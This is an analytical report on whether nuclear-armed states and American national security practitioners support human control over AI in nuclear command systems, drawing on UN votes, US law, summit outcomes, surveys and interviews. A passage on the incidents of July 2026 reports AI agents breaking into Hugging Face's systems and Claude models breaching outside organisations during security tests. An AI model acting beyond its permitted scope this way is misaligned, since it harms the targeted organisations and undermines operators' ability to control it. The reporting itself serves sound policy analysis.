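| United States | Human "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions (2022); human control over the decision (2024) | Against | Text did not reflect AI's potential benefits |
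| United Kingdom | Human political control at all times (2022) | Against | Same as the United States |
| France | Joint pledge with the United States and Britain (2022) | Against | Same as the United States |
| Russia | President decides (2024); no pledge on AI | Against | Nuclear-weapon states should discuss it first |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024) | Abstained | Similar to the other recognised nuclear powers |
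| India | Civilian leadership must authorise (2003) | Abstained | None reported |
| Pakistan | General support for human control of military AI (2026) | Abstained | Text left out wider risks and differences between states |
| Israel | None | Against | None reported |
| North Korea | "Automatic" retaliation in some cases (2022) | Against | None reported |

The votes are not a reliable measure of concern about AI. Britain, France and the United States voted against a demand that closely resembles their own pledge, so a "no" cannot simply mean that a government rejects human control. Judged by the votes alone, Britain, which promises human control at all times, would seem less concerned than India, which has never mentioned AI in its doctrine.

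Another vote helps to distinguish the possible motives. The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed, according to the United Nations press release. Five other states abstained, none of them nuclear-armed. Britain and France opposed the nuclear text but not the broader one, which suggests that they objected to something specific in the nuclear text. The United States and Russia opposed both, so their votes may reflect dislike of UN rules on military AI as much as any view about nuclear weapons. According to PressAfrik, the American position in October 2026 was that the UN is the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI.

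The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the 6 November result in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, as 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The balance had hardly changed by the final vote almost four weeks later.

The reasons governments gave are some evidence of what they think, though diplomats choose them for an audience. The United States, Britain and France objected that the drafters had ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3, so these governments expect AI to be useful there. That expectation is probably the most informative part of the episode. The resolution demands human control over NC3 systems, which include sensors and communications as well as the launch order, so a government could sincerely want a person to decide on nuclear use and still resist a demand that might restrict software for merging radar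 data.

Pakistan, by contrast, objected that the resolution left out risks outside NC3 and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and how much they disclose about them. The resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm human control. A state that relies on secrecy may find it harder to publish such a policy than to accept the principle of human control.

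Russia said the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter before the Assembly did. This objection is easier to test than the others, because those states had a chance to discuss it less than a year later.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. That divide showed again in December 2026, at a conference that no nuclear power attended. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that 75 countries which have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called there for the weapons to stay under human control.

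### American law and American purchases

The United States publishes more about its nuclear policy than any other nuclear-armed state, so its promises are the easiest to compare with its actions. In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, Congress made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section mentions the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

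Members of Congress thus protected the last steps in the chain. An AI system could still misread a radar signal or give the president bad advice without violating any of the listed safeguards. The section is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban on spending. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties had introduced a bill to ban federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

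The Biden administration had also given its 2022 pledge some force inside the government. In October 2024, its framework for national security agencies barred them from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Such an instruction binds officials more tightly than a speech at a conference, but a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

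Several senators have since tried to put firmer limits into law. Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March 2026 that would stop the Defense Department from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon. In June, Mark Kelly, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement, accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither of Kelly's bills had passed by late November, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for the *Epoch Times*. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and senators who worry about AI are more likely to do it, so these bills are better evidence of their sponsors' views than of Congress's.

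The Pentagon has mostly been trying to adopt AI faster. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend. One of the strategy's leading projects would build AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Hegseth also wanted future contracts to let the department use AI models for any lawful purpose.

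This is unusually frank evidence about how a nuclear decision maker weighs two risks. Hegseth put his name to a ranking that treats delay as the greater danger. But he was writing about the armed forces as a whole, and he could consistently want AI adopted quickly in logistics and more slowly in missile warning. The strategy makes it more likely that AI will enter nuclear planning through general-purpose tools, but it doesn't show that Hegseth wants AI involved in a launch.

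The contract terms led to a public fight with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day be necessary for defence. Pentagon officials said they did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier could not dictate what the armed forces did within the law. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

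Nuclear weapons came into the argument when, according to the *Washington Post*, Pentagon officials asked Amodei whether they could use Claude to help shoot down a hypothetical nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official claimed that Amodei told them to call the company to work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence. The two sides were arguing about how to respond with only a few minutes of warning, when either a rule requiring someone's permission or a mistake by the model might lead to deaths. Nobody in this exchange proposed letting AI launch a nuclear weapon.

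The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon objects to human control. It more strongly suggests that officials want to set the limits themselves and be free to change them. A government might behave this way whether it intended to keep its pledge or wanted to be free to abandon it.

American budgets include plenty of new equipment that could use AI. The Congressional Budget Office projected in April 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, including $79 billion to modernise command, control, communications and early warning. The $79 billion covers radios and satellites as well as software, and the office did not give a separate figure for AI. Frudd reports that Hegseth also announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI, which suggests there will be more room for AI in conventional forces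 as well.

American commanders have been more explicit about nuclear weapons. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision making but that the United States must never let it make the decisions. He commanded US nuclear forces, so his remark is more direct evidence of what decision makers think than most of what is available. But he was also repeating government policy, which a serving officer could hardly contradict in public.

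Spending elsewhere is harder to see. In its December 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon estimated that Chinese infrared satellites could detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and that a command centre could receive the alert within three to four minutes. If this is accurate, China has been paying for faster warning while promising human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two are compatible, but faster warning gives a leader the option of launching before the incoming missiles land, and therefore a reason to want fast analysis.

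Russia has built Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead, and Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. A person could order its launch, as with any missile, but the drone might then travel for days without a crew, and none of the pledges clearly covers that period.

### What happened in Shenzhen

In November 2026, Russia briefly seemed as though it might join the United States and China in a promise about AI and nuclear weapons. The three countries' leaders were due in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and their officials had been negotiating an agenda for weeks. The *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the proposals included a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Vedomosti's *Россия, США и Китай ведут переговоры по повестке насчет ИИ* (2026) carried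 the story in Russia and added that officials had nearly dropped North Korea's nuclear weapons and Ukraine from the agenda to concentrate on subjects where agreement was possible.

The signs were mixed even then. Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, a summary of several news reports, attributes Russia's caution to concern that formal limits could reduce its military freedom. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said only that "a broad range of issues is possible". China and the United States also disagreed about the format. Vedomosti, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that China wanted each leader to read a prepared statement, while the United States wanted a freer conversation.

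Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, thought the leaders might reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Hoje Macau also lists advance notice of missile launches and a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems as possible areas of agreement.

Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November, with the more modest result that Williams had considered possible. Their declaration, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026), has four points. In the last, the leaders repeat the sentence about nuclear war and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, human control, launch notices or cyberattacks. The White House's version, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), lists the United States first in the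 title, while the Chinese version lists China first.

The leaders committed themselves to little else. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in *The Korea Times*, notes that they announced no arms control talks and quotes Putin acknowledging that nobody would have to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), a scornful commentary for *Newsweek*, points out that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda.

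Trump and Xi did reach some kind of understanding when they met separately. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described it the following day on the television channel CNBC. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He added that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

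Bessent's account is far broader than the Lima statement, because it covers all military decisions, but it is also much vaguer. He did not mention nuclear weapons in those remarks, though a nuclear strike is presumably a major military action. A person can also be "involved" in a decision without being able to stop it. The wording of his first sentence even implies that AI makes military decisions and people take part.

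No written text settles what the presidents meant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that the understanding was missing from every statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua account in which Xi proposed to Trump that their countries work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which applies to AI in general. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but didn't explain them. The two governments have at least been setting up a way to discuss the details. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on a channel for notifying each other of AI-related threats.

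In Shenzhen, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers agreed on four points, but human control of nuclear weapons was not among them. This raises doubts about Russia's explanation of its UN vote. Its diplomats had wanted the nuclear-weapon states to discuss AI among themselves first, and the subject was reportedly on the draft agenda in Shenzhen. Britain and France were absent, so Russia could say that the discussion it wanted still hasn't taken place. China or the United States may also have blocked the sentence, or the leaders may have run out of time in a meeting of about 90 minutes. The unnamed sources may also have exaggerated how far the proposal had got.

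In Shenzhen, Trump also gave rare evidence of what someone with the authority to order a nuclear strike thinks of AI in general. VOA quotes him calling it "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and saying "we have to be careful". According to Frudd, he was blunter about the race with China, telling reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." A president who believes that has a strong reason to avoid any agreement that might slow his own side down, and he may accept human control over nuclear weapons partly because it would not. Bessent drew a similar distinction, saying that the understanding with Xi had nothing to do with competition.

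### What specialists in China and Russia write

Published work by specialists is at best indirect evidence of what nuclear decision makers think. The specialists do not decide on nuclear use and may have little access to those who do, and in China and Russia they have to consider what they can safely publish. Their work can still show which dangers their countries' experts discuss.

The American researcher Lora Saalman reads Chinese military writing in the original. In *Fear of False Negatives* (2018), she argued that Chinese experts worried less about false alarms, the usual Western concern, than about missing a real surprise attack. American weapons that are fast or hard to detect could destroy much of a smaller arsenal before its owner reacted. Someone with this fear would see machine learning in early warning as a safety measure, and might accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer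 missed attacks. China has since enlarged its arsenal, which should have eased the fear somewhat, so her finding needs retesting.

More recent Chinese views come mainly from joint work with Americans. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports on a dialogue between specialists from the two countries whose work helps inform official talks. The specialists describe an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves one government with minutes to decide whether the other has attacked it. This system is outside the nuclear forces, so the scenario could happen without either government breaking a pledge of human control. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) pairs an American and a Chinese perspective on which uses of AI in national security are acceptable. Chinese specialists who join such projects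 probably favour cooperation more than their colleagues do.

Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council in Washington, is less reassuring about the Chinese armed forces. He told VOA that they want AI so that they can make decisions faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. Liao is an outside analyst and was talking about military AI in general.

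There is less published evidence on Russia, and it is more concerned with surviving an attack. Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in a 2018 interview with the weekly *Zvezda* that Perimeter still worked and that engineers had improved it. But he complained that few missiles would be left for it to launch after an American first strike. He seemed to regard automation as an ordinary part of deterrence. He is only one retired officer, so his views cannot be taken as the Kremlin's, and he was speaking before the current generation of AI existed.

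### How much consensus is there?

There is a reasonable case that the nuclear-armed states already agree on human control. Four of them have promised it. Despite competing in AI, China and the United States have endorsed some version of it under two American presidents from different parties. No government has openly claimed the right to let a machine start a nuclear war, and even North Korea's law can be read as an instruction to officers rather than to a machine. Of the six states whose reasons for not supporting resolution 80/23 are known, none argued for automated launch. Officials and specialists also support human control in surveys. Leaders have a further reason to keep the promise, because it protects their own power.

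Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a related reason for optimism, suggesting that states may find agreements on AI in nuclear weapons easier to reach than other agreements on either subject. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control doesn't require any state to give up warheads. Traditional arms control has made little progress recently. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and the NPT review conference that year ended without an agreed document.

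The consensus is shallow because governments agree most readily about the one step where no state is known to want AI. Suppose software reports a 97% chance that an attack is under way, recommends three responses and deletes a fourth as ineffective, and a president picks one of the three with four minutes left. A human would have controlled "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so both parties to the Lima statement could say they had kept their word. The American formula of 2022 would cover the software's estimate if it was "critical to informing" the president, which it plainly was. But the formula would still be satisfied if an officer had glanced at the estimate before passing it on.

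The states may define NC3 differently, since the American definition includes planning and the Chinese one mostly does not. A promise to keep humans in control of NC3 would then cover an American AI planning tool but might not cover the same tool in China, even if both sides acted in good faith.

Nobody can check the promises either. Inspectors under New START could count missiles, but whether a system waits for a person might depend on a setting in a program that no state would show to a rival. Such statements may also do little to restrain the states that make them. On 3 January 2022, Russia and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the sentence that the three leaders later repeated in Shenzhen. As Croucher points out, Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after that endorsement and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons.

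Some commitments are harder to make or reverse than others, however. China had to move from its earlier position to accept the Lima statement, and Congress would have to pass another law to reverse section 1638. If most promises take almost no effort to make, a refusal to make one also needs explaining. Russia could have signed a statement on human control without obviously constraining its existing forces, since Perimeter, by most accounts, leaves the last step to an officer. Its reluctance may mean that the Kremlin wants to keep the option of automating more, likes rivals to wonder whether it already has, or is saving the concession to trade for something else. Only the first of these would reveal an unusual view of the risks of AI.

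## Surveys of officials and specialists

People answering a confidential survey do not have to defend a government's vote or worry about how a rival will read their answers. The most direct recent survey on AI and nuclear weapons is *AI and the Future of National Security*, which the Institute for Security and Technology published in September 2026. It had more than 70 questions and covered 111 American national security practitioners. Almost all wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they were divided over whether AI belongs in the systems around that decision.

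### Who answered

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) developed the questions between January and March 2026 with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions. The Future of Life Institute funded the work. This non-profit also published a call to ban superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

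The survey sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest other people, and offered $150 to those who finished. The 111 respondents, all based in the United States, took part between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Sixteen answered in an interview and the rest online.

Of the 111, 87% were working or had worked in the US government, for a median of ten years. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the president's executive office. They included former under secretaries, senior directors on the National Security Council staff and retired lieutenant generals. Some of these posts involve advising a president. The published figures do not separate people still in government from those who have left.

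Few of the respondents were nuclear specialists. Only 15%, fewer than 20 people, named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a main area of expertise, while 55% named technology or technology policy and 35% named defence, a category that included command and control.

### What they said about nuclear weapons

When the institute asked all respondents which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm, 96% said that humans should take any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not autonomously control NC3. Fewer supported a ban on AI starting military actions that could lead to escalation between states (70%) or on lethal weapons that act without human authorisation (56%).

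It was easy for these respondents to agree with the 96%, because human control was already American policy. Congress, like the survey respondents, agreed most readily on the launch decision. The Institute for Security and Technology also reports that in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

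Forty-two respondents, most of them defence and CBRN experts, then answered an optional section on nuclear weapons. The table gives their main answers.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Putting current and near-term AI into NC3 | Very concerning 29%; somewhat concerning 21%; neutral or mixed 29%; positive 21% |
| Risks ranked in the top three | Erroneous or ambiguous AI output 62%; automation bias under time pressure 62%; limited transparency 52% |
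| Effect of AI on deterrence or strategic stability | Some effect 76%; no significant change 12% |
| An arms race over AI in NC3 | At least moderately concerned 72% |
| What arms control should include | Confidence-building measures 72%; red lines on specific uses 62%; AI to help verify treaties 59% |

Confidence-building measures include telling a rival how one's country uses AI in NC3. Far fewer respondents (26%) favoured relying only on informal norms, and 5% wanted to keep AI out of arms control altogether.

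If all 42 answered the question about NC3, 21 were concerned, 12 were neutral or had mixed views and 9 were positive. The institute fairly describes these views as tilting negative, but half of the group did not say that the risks outweighed the benefits. Some respondents wanted to cap the role of AI in nuclear decisions, while others wanted the national laboratories to build up their AI capability for all their work. They agreed more about the government, and almost none thought it was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

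The two leading risks are closely connected, since automation bias makes people more likely to accept a false warning. But the institute describes one of these risks as faulty AI-assisted "strategic warning" in its summary and as faulty "recommendations" in its detailed results. A false warning could persuade a president that missiles are coming when none are, while a bad recommendation could lead a president to choose the wrong response to a real attack. Better sensors might prevent false warnings but would do little to prevent bad recommendations.

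In their written comments, respondents mostly feared an accident during a crisis, not a deliberate attack. One worried about leaders who were overconfident that AI could predict how an adversary would respond. Others feared that a weaker state might build an AI version of the "dead hand" and that it would malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect weaker states to be the most tempted by automation.

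Respondents saw the clearest benefit in verification. They thought AI could improve the monitoring of nuclear weapons and make a miscalculation between nuclear powers less likely. One suggested that better monitoring might make it possible to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

All 111 respondents also answered a broader question about the speed of AI development. The largest group, 38%, chose a balance between speed and safety, while 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 2% strongly favoured speed. A few months earlier, Pete Hegseth, who can set policy as defense secretary, had put speed first in his AI strategy. The strategy was about military adoption, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that experienced practitioners share the views of the people in charge.

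### Software they might trust

In their written comments, respondents also drew a distinction that the percentages don't show between deterministic models, whose results a person can trace back to the inputs, and generative models, such as large language models. They thought deterministic models might earn trust in nuclear systems, but several said generative models could not.

Their argument was largely about time. One respondent said of language models that "you have to check EVERYTHING they put out", and in a nuclear crisis there may be no time to do that. Checking the answer properly uses up the time that the software was supposed to save, but if officers skip the check, the president may act on made-up information.

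This objection is much weaker when there is time to check the AI's output. For example, an analyst who uses a language model to search old inspection reports can look up each passage it cites before anyone acts on it. The 42 respondents made a similar distinction when they rated how far they would trust current AI with different NC3 functions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, their trust was limited to protective functions and collapsed for command authority.

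Traceability also has limits. Engineers may be able to trace a mistake like the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to its cause weeks later, but the officer on duty has only minutes. A traceable program helps that officer only if it shows its evidence in a form they can judge quickly.

The question about NC3 covered "current and near-term AI" as a whole, without this distinction. Someone who would welcome a traceable program for merging radar data but reject a language model as a presidential adviser could reasonably have chosen "neutral or mixed", or "concerning" if language models came to mind first. Some of the apparent disagreement among the 42 may therefore be because they had different kinds of AI in mind. The institute does not say how many respondents drew the distinction. Its staff used language models to help find themes in the comments and then read the full text themselves.

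### What 42 answers can support

A small sample can mislead by chance alone. For a random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For the 50% of 42 respondents who were concerned about AI in NC3, this gives:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 42) ≈ 0.15

If the 42 specialists had been a random sample, the true share who were concerned could plausibly have been anywhere from 35% to 65%. The gap between the 29% who were neutral and the 21% who were positive could easily be due to chance. The gap between the 50% who were concerned and the 21% who were positive would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The 96% result for human control is much firmer, because with 111 people its margin of error would be only about 4 points.

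But this was a convenience sample, and the formula does not account for errors caused by who chose to take part. Over 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges that it probably reached too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. Even if every respondent came from the 350 invitations, fewer than a third of those invited completed the survey.

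A survey can overstate concern if concerned specialists are more likely to take part. Suppose that 100 of 300 eligible specialists are concerned about AI in NC3. If 20% of the concerned group and 10% of the others take part, the sample will contain 20 people from each group, so half of the respondents will be concerned, compared with a third of all eligible specialists. Inviting ten times as many people would not correct this if the concerned ones were still twice as likely to accept.

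The bias could also run the other way. People who build a career on military AI may be more optimistic about AI than colleagues who have worked with nuclear weapons for decades without needing it. But the people with AI experience probably had real opinions about AI before anyone asked.

Other features of the design could have had smaller effects on the results. The institute showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which can favour answers near the top. The 16 people who answered in an interview may have felt more pressure to give a respectable answer, although the institute doubts that this changed the overall results.

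Some of the survey's headline numbers also need careful reading. The press release from the Institute for Security and Technology states that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In the full results, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave to this outcome, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 15% to 75%. The release also says that a majority of experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority was 34 of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions (61%), out of 111 respondents.

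### The incidents of July 2026

The survey closed on 15 July. The next day Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during security tests. More disclosures came in August from the British government's AI Security Institute and from press reports about a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

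Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's release that these incidents all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results. Some had happened earlier, though. The attack on Hugging Face ended two days before the deadline, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the problems at Anthropic back to April. But respondents could not have known about them from public sources, so the survey records opinion from just before the news broke.

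It is hard to guess how the nuclear answers would have changed. Respondents had mainly feared that AI would give bad information and that people would believe it. In the July incidents, software acted outside its limits and attacked someone else's systems. An official who read about them might worry more about an AI agent reaching a nuclear command network from outside, without changing their view of using AI to analyse satellite images. Many respondents already doubted that people could keep control. When the institute asked its cybersecurity group whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope, nobody was highly confident, and nearly half said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

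Opinion may also have changed while the survey was open. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, so people who answered in May were judging a different "current" AI from those who answered in July. Splitting the nuclear group by date would leave about 21 people in each half, with a margin of error of about 21 points even if the samples were random. Nobody has published a repeat of the survey since the disclosures.

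### Earlier surveys of specialists

Specialists were already worried about emerging technologies before language models became widely known. For *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), Onderco and Zutt of Erasmus University Rotterdam surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision makers. They concluded that emerging technologies destabilise nuclear deterrence by increasing nuclear risk. They had presented their findings at a webinar in October 2020, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020), so the responses predate ChatGPT by more than two years.

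Like other work from the period, the study also treated AI as one technology among several, alongside cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles. *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability* (Favaro, 2021) introduced a long King's College London report on how emerging technologies as a group might affect stability in a crisis. In assessments published by the European Leadership Network, experts were most concerned about the nuclear risk from deepfakes and from the jamming or spoofing of satellites. They thought these could do great damage and would be relatively feasible to use.

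Those experts worried about an enemy corrupting the information leaders receive. The 42 American respondents in 2026 worried more about errors by a country's own software and its officers' readiness to believe them. This difference does not establish a trend, because the researchers asked different people different questions, and the 2026 list of risks did not include deepfakes. Only the general direction of the answers is comparable, and in both periods the specialists who took part expected new technology to make nuclear weapons more dangerous.

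### Officers and cadets

Military officers are closer than most policy specialists to the people who would handle a warning or carry out an order. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the American armed forces draw their generals and admirals. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate descriptions with several randomly varied features so that a researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately.

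The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, expected civilian deaths and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous and 0.68 when humans and AI shared control. Officers also trusted manual operation somewhat less than shared control. Greater precision raised trust from 0.59 to 0.70. Civilian deaths mattered most, and trust fell to 0.47 when the technology caused the most deaths.

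These officers' average trust in full autonomy was still above the middle of the scale, so they did not treat it as an absolute limit. They were more wary of autonomous strikes than of autonomy in general. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision", which is similar to what governments say about nuclear weapons. But the difference between 0.59 and 0.68 is small compared with the 96% who drew a red line at nuclear use, so an officer's general attitude to military AI may not reliably predict that officer's views on nuclear weapons.

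Telling officers that China or Russia had adopted the technology did not measurably change their trust in it. If fear of falling behind drives the adoption of military AI, it may do so by making officers willing to use systems they trust no more than before. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. At least some of the officers who would have to use military AI seem to find outside rules reassuring, although American diplomats voted against the UN's resolutions on the subject.

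Lushenko interprets his results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers rated equipment for a conventional war. He acknowledges that a questionnaire cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. He also teaches at one of the two colleges, which may have made some officers more careful about what they wrote.

Asking people whether they trust AI does not show whether they follow it when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadet then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change the answer.

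The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the AI's advice was correct in many of those trials. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or a machine.

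This result suggests that training might reduce automation bias, which 62% of the nuclear group ranked among their top three risks. But training may not have been the cause, because the cadets were better at the task to begin with and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were also no better than the public at accepting correct advice, and rejecting correct advice can kill people too. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

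The finding is hard to apply to nuclear weapons mainly because the researchers measured automation bias only in rounds where cadets could check the advice against a picture. An officer in a warning centre may have nothing similar to check against. Low automation bias among the cadets in those rounds is therefore weak evidence of what happens when no check is available, and the 42 respondents said the lack of any quick, independent check is what makes AI so dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

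### The people no survey has reached

Researchers have also surveyed soldiers' attitudes to AI outside the United States. Lushenko cites a survey of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, who seem to weigh much the same factors as the Americans. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* mentions research on Australian and South Korean soldiers, most of it descriptive. These studies deal with military AI in general, and neither Australia nor South Korea has nuclear weapons.

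No known published survey has asked serving heads of government, commanders of nuclear forces or launch crews about AI in NC3. No known survey has asked officers in early-warning centres either, although the automation bias that American specialists fear would probably begin with them. Nor does any known survey on this subject cover officials or officers in Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. British legislators have taken part in an experiment on automated launch systems, but nobody appears to have surveyed the ministers and officials who would advise a prime minister.

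Translating the American questionnaire would not be enough to fill these gaps. An American official who ranks "erroneous" AI-assisted warning as a top risk is probably worried about false alarms and wants a less sensitive warning system. A Chinese officer could choose the same answer out of the fear of missed attacks that Lora Saalman described, and want a more sensitive system.

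## Interviews and closed-door meetings

Chris McGuire, who proposed the American pledge on AI and nuclear weapons while at the White House, believes that a president must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On a questionnaire, he would join the 96% of American practitioners who drew a red line at that decision. But he said on the ChinaTalk podcast that he meant only the first use. After that, he expected AI to make a great many decisions, "potentially even including employment decisions", meaning decisions to use more nuclear weapons.

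A long interview can bring out an exception like this because the interviewer can ask what happens next. It can also show what someone means by "AI" and which dangers they think of before seeing a list. In a closed-door meeting, people can argue with each other, and they may speak more freely if their comments won't be published under their names. But without the names, outsiders can't tell how much each speaker knew.

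### Two memories of one sentence

Pranay Vaddi, McGuire's fellow guest, now works at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and was speaking for himself. He recalled that when AI came up, people in nuclear policy generally replied, "We have a lot of other problems." They were worried about how many more weapons the United States needed, about modernisation programmes that were late and over budget, and about Chinese and Russian pressure on American allies. Most did not see what AI would change. Researchers could easily have missed these reasons if they had used a survey that asked people to rate their concern about AI.

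The two men remember the origin of the 2022 pledge differently. Vaddi said the drafters of the Nuclear Posture Review and the leaders who approved it wanted it to mention AI. McGuire said the sentence "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry". If McGuire is right, the broadest American pledge on AI and nuclear weapons is weak evidence of what senior officials believed, because few of them were paying attention to it.

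Vaddi acknowledged that McGuire was more involved at the time, which favours McGuire's version. But McGuire had worked for the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended restrictions of this kind in 2021. As an early advocate of the idea, McGuire may remember colleagues as more indifferent than they were.

They also disagreed about how soon AI might help sensors find missile submarines. McGuire was "profoundly worried" about this and thought the United States could not count on hiding its submarines even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi did not think such detection was close. A survey about AI in NC3 would probably have missed this fear because it does not concern software inside NC3, although the fear could affect how ready a government is to launch its land-based missiles quickly.

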